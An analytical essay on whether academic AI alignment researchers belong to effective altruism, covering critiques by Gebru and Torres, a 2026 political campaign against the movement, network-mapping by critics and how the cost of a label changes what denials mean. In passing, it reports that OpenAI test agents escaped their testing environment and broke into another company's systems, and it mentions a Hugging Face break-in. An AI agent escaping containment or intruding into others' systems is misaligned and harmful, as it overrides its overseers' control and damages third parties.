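Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper ended her time there in 2020. At the end of November 2022, soon after the FTX scandal broke, she argued in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, that the movement was driving the AI safety research agenda. In her account, its influence came mainly from billionaires such as Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had put large sums into preventing an imagined superintelligence from destroying humanity. She thought this money drew attention away from the harm that existing systems do to marginalised people, and that it helped to start the companies racing to build the kind of system the donors feared.

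The evidence on companies supports her. In the September 2026 Axios article *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner reports that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and that Time found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres then criticized a wider group of movements, for which they coined the term "TESCREAL" in 2023. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an opinion piece in Imperial College's student newspaper, lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and extropians were an early, very optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect machines to become far more intelligent than people and mostly look forward to it. Cosmists hope that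 humans or their successors will spread through space.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), published in the same *First Monday* special issue as the paper by Ahmed and her colleagues, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share ancestors, members and a promise of utopia. They trace transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenicists, and they think the promised utopia explains why wealthy people are trying to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that engineers can't test such a system as they would a speech transcription program, because nobody can list the conditions under which a machine meant to do everything has to work. They would rather people built systems with a defined task.

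Torres (2026), who knew the field from inside, recalls in the 18 September newsletter *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in 2019 that effective altruism "is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed but came to agree within months, and now calls the movement a dangerous cult. The anecdote is second-hand and Torres does not name the colleague, but it suggests that, years before FTX collapsed, someone could work at a university centre for existential risk and detest the movement that outsiders associate with such centres.

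### Whether the argument fits professors

Gebru's claim about money fits university researchers fairly well. EA-linked funders paid for much of the early work, and in at least one case a funder openly paid people, the two Princeton doctoral students, to move towards alignment. The claim would hold even if no recipient cared about the movement. It is weaker for researchers whose aims came before the grant, such as Russell and Krueger.

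The claim about ideology fits alignment professors much less well, because it is meant to explain why people try to build artificial general intelligence, and these professors mostly aren't trying to build it. Krueger wants governments to control the chips that companies need to build it and, like Gebru and Torres, condemns the wish for AI to replace humanity. Russell wants people to keep power over machines forever, which fits poorly with transhumanism. Aaronson accepts being called a rationalist, the R in TESCREAL, but that doesn't commit him to the other six ideologies.

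Gebru and Torres can reply that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it both assume it is coming, and that the warnings advertise the product. That is a fair challenge to anyone's forecast of what the technology will do. But someone might expect superintelligence for reasons unrelated to utopia, for example because OpenAI's test agents escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

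The origins of a field's ideas are also a poor guide to what its researchers believe now. A doctoral student can use Bostrom's term "existential risk" without sharing his hopes for enhanced humans. John Q (2023), in *In defence of effective altruism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst form of ad hominem argument. He was defending evidence-based aid to the poor, and he granted that some people around the movement had bizarre ideas. Gebru and Torres don't always make that mistake, though. It's reasonable to ask whether a research topic deserves its share of students and money if it grew because donors with unusual beliefs paid for it, though the answer could still be yes.

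Criticism from the left in autumn 2026 was mostly about patrons. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* concentrates on Moskovitz, Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and on how the philosophy can excuse great wealth, though it acknowledges that this isn't true of everyone who subscribes to it. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published on 23 November 2026, the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. But holding an EA-linked grant doesn't necessarily show membership. The open call of April 2022, though an old example, paid established machine learning professors such as Blei and Klein.

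### The campaign of autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. The government's attacks began after that, and on 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

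By the next day, Scribner reported, the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, said EA-linked organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted regulation and would weaken the country against China. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump raising his fist, with a caption saying the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

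The following week, a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for Axios, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there wrote it. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (Some effective altruists want to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp.) Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser named Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. Curi and Caputo mention no university researcher among the people named in the memo.

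Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared effective altruism to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE. In both, he wrote, a few people claim special knowledge of where history is heading and use it to justify restricting everyone else. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* describes a longer essay in which he accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

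The label is politically useful because it turns an argument about a technology into an argument about a group of people. In the Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The movement is an easy target, since about 70 per cent of its members lean left and most are young, white, male and highly educated, according to a 2024 survey. But Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and hardly any of those people can be effective altruists.

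Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks. He concedes that well-funded groups are also trying hard to publicise the risks, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

As more people used the label, its meaning broadened. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* describes effective altruists in AI as "identifiable through their apocalyptic prophecies, hubris, and moral claims of superiority". The first of these criteria would include Hendrycks, who predicts a catastrophe but rejects the movement. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), a much friendlier essay by a blogger with many rationalist friends, renames the rationalist community "the EA formation". That label would cover Aaronson, who has called himself a Rationalist.

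### What the network maps count

*The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed account of who is connected to whom. It claims that effective altruists planned to use the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and an open letter by AI company employees to win public support for a slowdown, and it links the people involved to the movement in several ways.

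| Tie | Example in The Stanford Review | What it shows about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Founding an EA group | Beth Barnes of the non-profit METR founded one at Exeter in 2015 | Membership, at least then |
| EA Forum account | Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research, since 2021 | Some participation |
| Past employer | Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked at the Future of Humanity Institute | Contact with the movement |
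| An employer's donors | FTX money to Longview Philanthropy | Very little |
| Marriages, housemates and former partners | Several | Acquaintance |

Page Hedley's case shows how the method can go wrong. He helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, which gave organisational support to the employees' letter. The writers note that he was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, and that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the fund ended in November 2022, more than a year before he took the job, so the payment is evidence about Longview but almost none about him. If every past donor to an employer counted as a tie for its staff, a historian whom Cornell hired in 2024 would have a tie to Bankman-Fried, because the Future Fund announced a grant for work in the university's mathematics department.

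The writers are still right that Hedley has links to the movement. He has had an active EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at the EA Global conference in 2016. He chose to do both, but they don't show what he calls himself now. The same is true of several others on the list. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR and Redwood's investigation of the break-in, co-founded the EA group at Berkeley, which establishes that she has been an effective altruist without any mention of her marriage.

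The map names no sitting professor. Wijk, who worked at a university institute before leaving for METR, comes closest. The writers call the Future of Humanity Institute an EA research group, so their method ties anyone who worked there to EA, whatever that person thought of the movement. The writers also missed a professor whom their own rules would have included. They write that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, introduce Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a co-founder.

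The ties don't establish a plan, either. People who have worried about AI for ten years would likely respond to the same alarming incident without anyone directing them. The writers' better evidence is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. This shows he arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do.

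The news site Protos used a similar chain of connections in an article about student protests. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* links effective altruism to Irreplaceable, a campaign recruiting students for walkouts at more than 100 colleges, through a strategist who also works for the "effective altruism-funded" Center for AI Safety. The strategist is not the only link, since the founder of an AI safety fellowship had described the campaign as originating at the centre. The centre's funding is also documented. But Hendrycks, who heads the centre, was urging the government that same month to guard against utilitarians at AI companies, so Protos' conclusion that the protests could benefit "the effective altruism agenda" is doubtful.

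On the evening before she planned to release her map of the network, a blogger who writes as DataRepublican explained why she was making it. She wrote that after Coxon's post, right-wing users of X began tracing the money behind calls for a slowdown, and that the effective altruist label kept turning up. According to her, the movement's members count lives equally across places and times, don't always put human health first, sideline theology, work mostly in science and engineering, and are often neurodivergent. Only the first few of these traits concern doctrine, and working in science or engineering is equally true of computer scientists outside the movement.

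DataRepublican mainly argues that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because any chance multiplied by an enormous loss outweighs everything else. She objects that nobody can calculate future value. This is a serious objection to longtermism, and some philosophers make a version of it, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on longtermism. One of her examples also weakens the case for treating such worries as a sign of effective altruism. She thinks many conservatives would refuse research that might prevent a flu pandemic if it carried a 1 per cent risk of releasing a virus that kills 10 million people. Bengio reasons in much the same way when he calls a 1 per cent chance of disaster from AI unacceptable.

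### Professors under attack, and their answers

Two professors, Tegmark and Krueger, came under political attack in 2026, but under a label other than effective altruism. In the spring, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI with American and Chinese scientists, including Tegmark. Attacks followed, and the journalist Robert Wright argued in Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* that the attackers' wealthy backers cared less about cooperation with China than about Sanders's proposal to pause the building of data centres. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, dates the essay to May and says it is about a pro-AI lobby that smeared Sanders, Tegmark and Krueger as "China stooges".

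Tegmark also drew criticism from the other side. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna grouped him with "x-riskers" and described the panel as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism". Within a few weeks, opponents had called him a dupe of China and a believer in science fiction, but neither label was "effective altruist".

Effective altruists have been more willing to associate themselves with a professor. The EA Forum's *People* page lists Russell under computer science, beside Yudkowsky and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. But the page covers figures associated with the community "or with popular ideas in the community", so including Russell doesn't imply that he belongs to it.

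No university alignment researcher is known to have responded to the autumn campaign by accepting the label, denying it or declining to discuss it. Russell gave interviews about extinction and regulation during those months, apparently without addressing the label. The academics in the AFP explainer that The Standard ran were philosophers, among them Theodore Lechterman of IE University in Madrid, who explained why a movement based on data appeals to engineers. The silence of alignment professors is weak evidence of whether they accept the label, since reporters seem not to have asked them.

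The clearest acceptance came from Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), he wrote that he first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He defended the movement's record on poverty and its members' worry about superintelligence, which he traced to Alan Turing in the 1950s. But Singer doesn't do alignment research, and his association with the movement had been public from the start.

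The denials come from industry. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, who said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), published in October by an attendee of the movement's conferences since 2017, says that much of the movement "isn't speaking up" while the administration singles it out. Olvera adds that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone.

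As of late November 2026, no university researcher is known to have lost a grant, a post or an invitation because of the campaign. The closest case is an invitation that Amodei didn't get, but White House officials had advised against a meeting with Trump months earlier, before the posts began, because "Dario's a little too weird". Grant decisions take months and reviewers rarely publish their reasons, so an effect could exist unnoticed. The Defense Department also funds university computer science, and its research agency once funded Russell. A professor applying there now has a practical reason to avoid the label, even if nobody at the agency has ever asked about it.

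### How a cost changes what answers mean

People are less likely to claim a label that might hurt them. When a label carries that risk, denying it is weaker evidence of distance from the movement, and accepting it is stronger evidence of belonging. Suppose a reporter asks alignment researchers whether they are effective altruists. If the label is harmless, most members say yes, and so do a few non-members who like the movement or hope for a grant. If it could hurt them, many members deny it or decline to answer, and almost no outsider claims it.

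| | Harmless label | Costly label |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 members: yes / no / decline | 140 / 10 / 50 | 60 / 60 / 80 |
| The 800 others: yes / no / decline | 40 / 680 / 80 | 4 / 716 / 80 |
| Members among those who say yes | 78% | 94% |
| Members among those who say no | 1% | 8% |
| Members among those who decline | 38% | 50% |

Even when the label carries a penalty, 92 per cent of the denials are true, because most of the researchers aren't members. A refusal to answer is harder to interpret. If 200 non-members also decline, perhaps because they have EA-linked grants or friends in the movement, the share of members among those who decline falls to 29 per cent.

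The date of a statement therefore matters. Hendrycks denied being an effective altruist in 2023 and 2024, when FTX and the OpenAI board fight had already damaged the movement's reputation but no government department was attacking it. Those denials are better evidence of his views than a first denial in October 2026 would be. Nanda's decision to keep the label after FTX is good evidence for the same reason.

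How much the label harms a researcher also depends on the audience. The Pentagon's hostility might hurt an engineer who wants a defence grant, but it could help one among colleagues who despise Trump. Some of those colleagues might defend effective altruists out of solidarity, which would make a researcher's acceptance of the label less informative than the table suggests. Researchers can also sidestep the question, as Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, did when he told AFP that effective altruism is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", according to the Khaleej Times.

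Denying membership may not protect a researcher much. Amodei had repeatedly said he wasn't a member, but the memo's writer still placed him at the foundation of the movement. The people making maps look at accounts, employers, donors and friends, so a researcher who wants to stay off them has more to gain by cutting visible ties than by denying membership. She might delete a forum account, skip a conference or ask a funder to keep her grant anonymous. If many researchers do that, the forums and grant databases will become worse evidence of who is close to the movement, and someone who searches them in a few years could mistake the researchers' caution for a change of mind.
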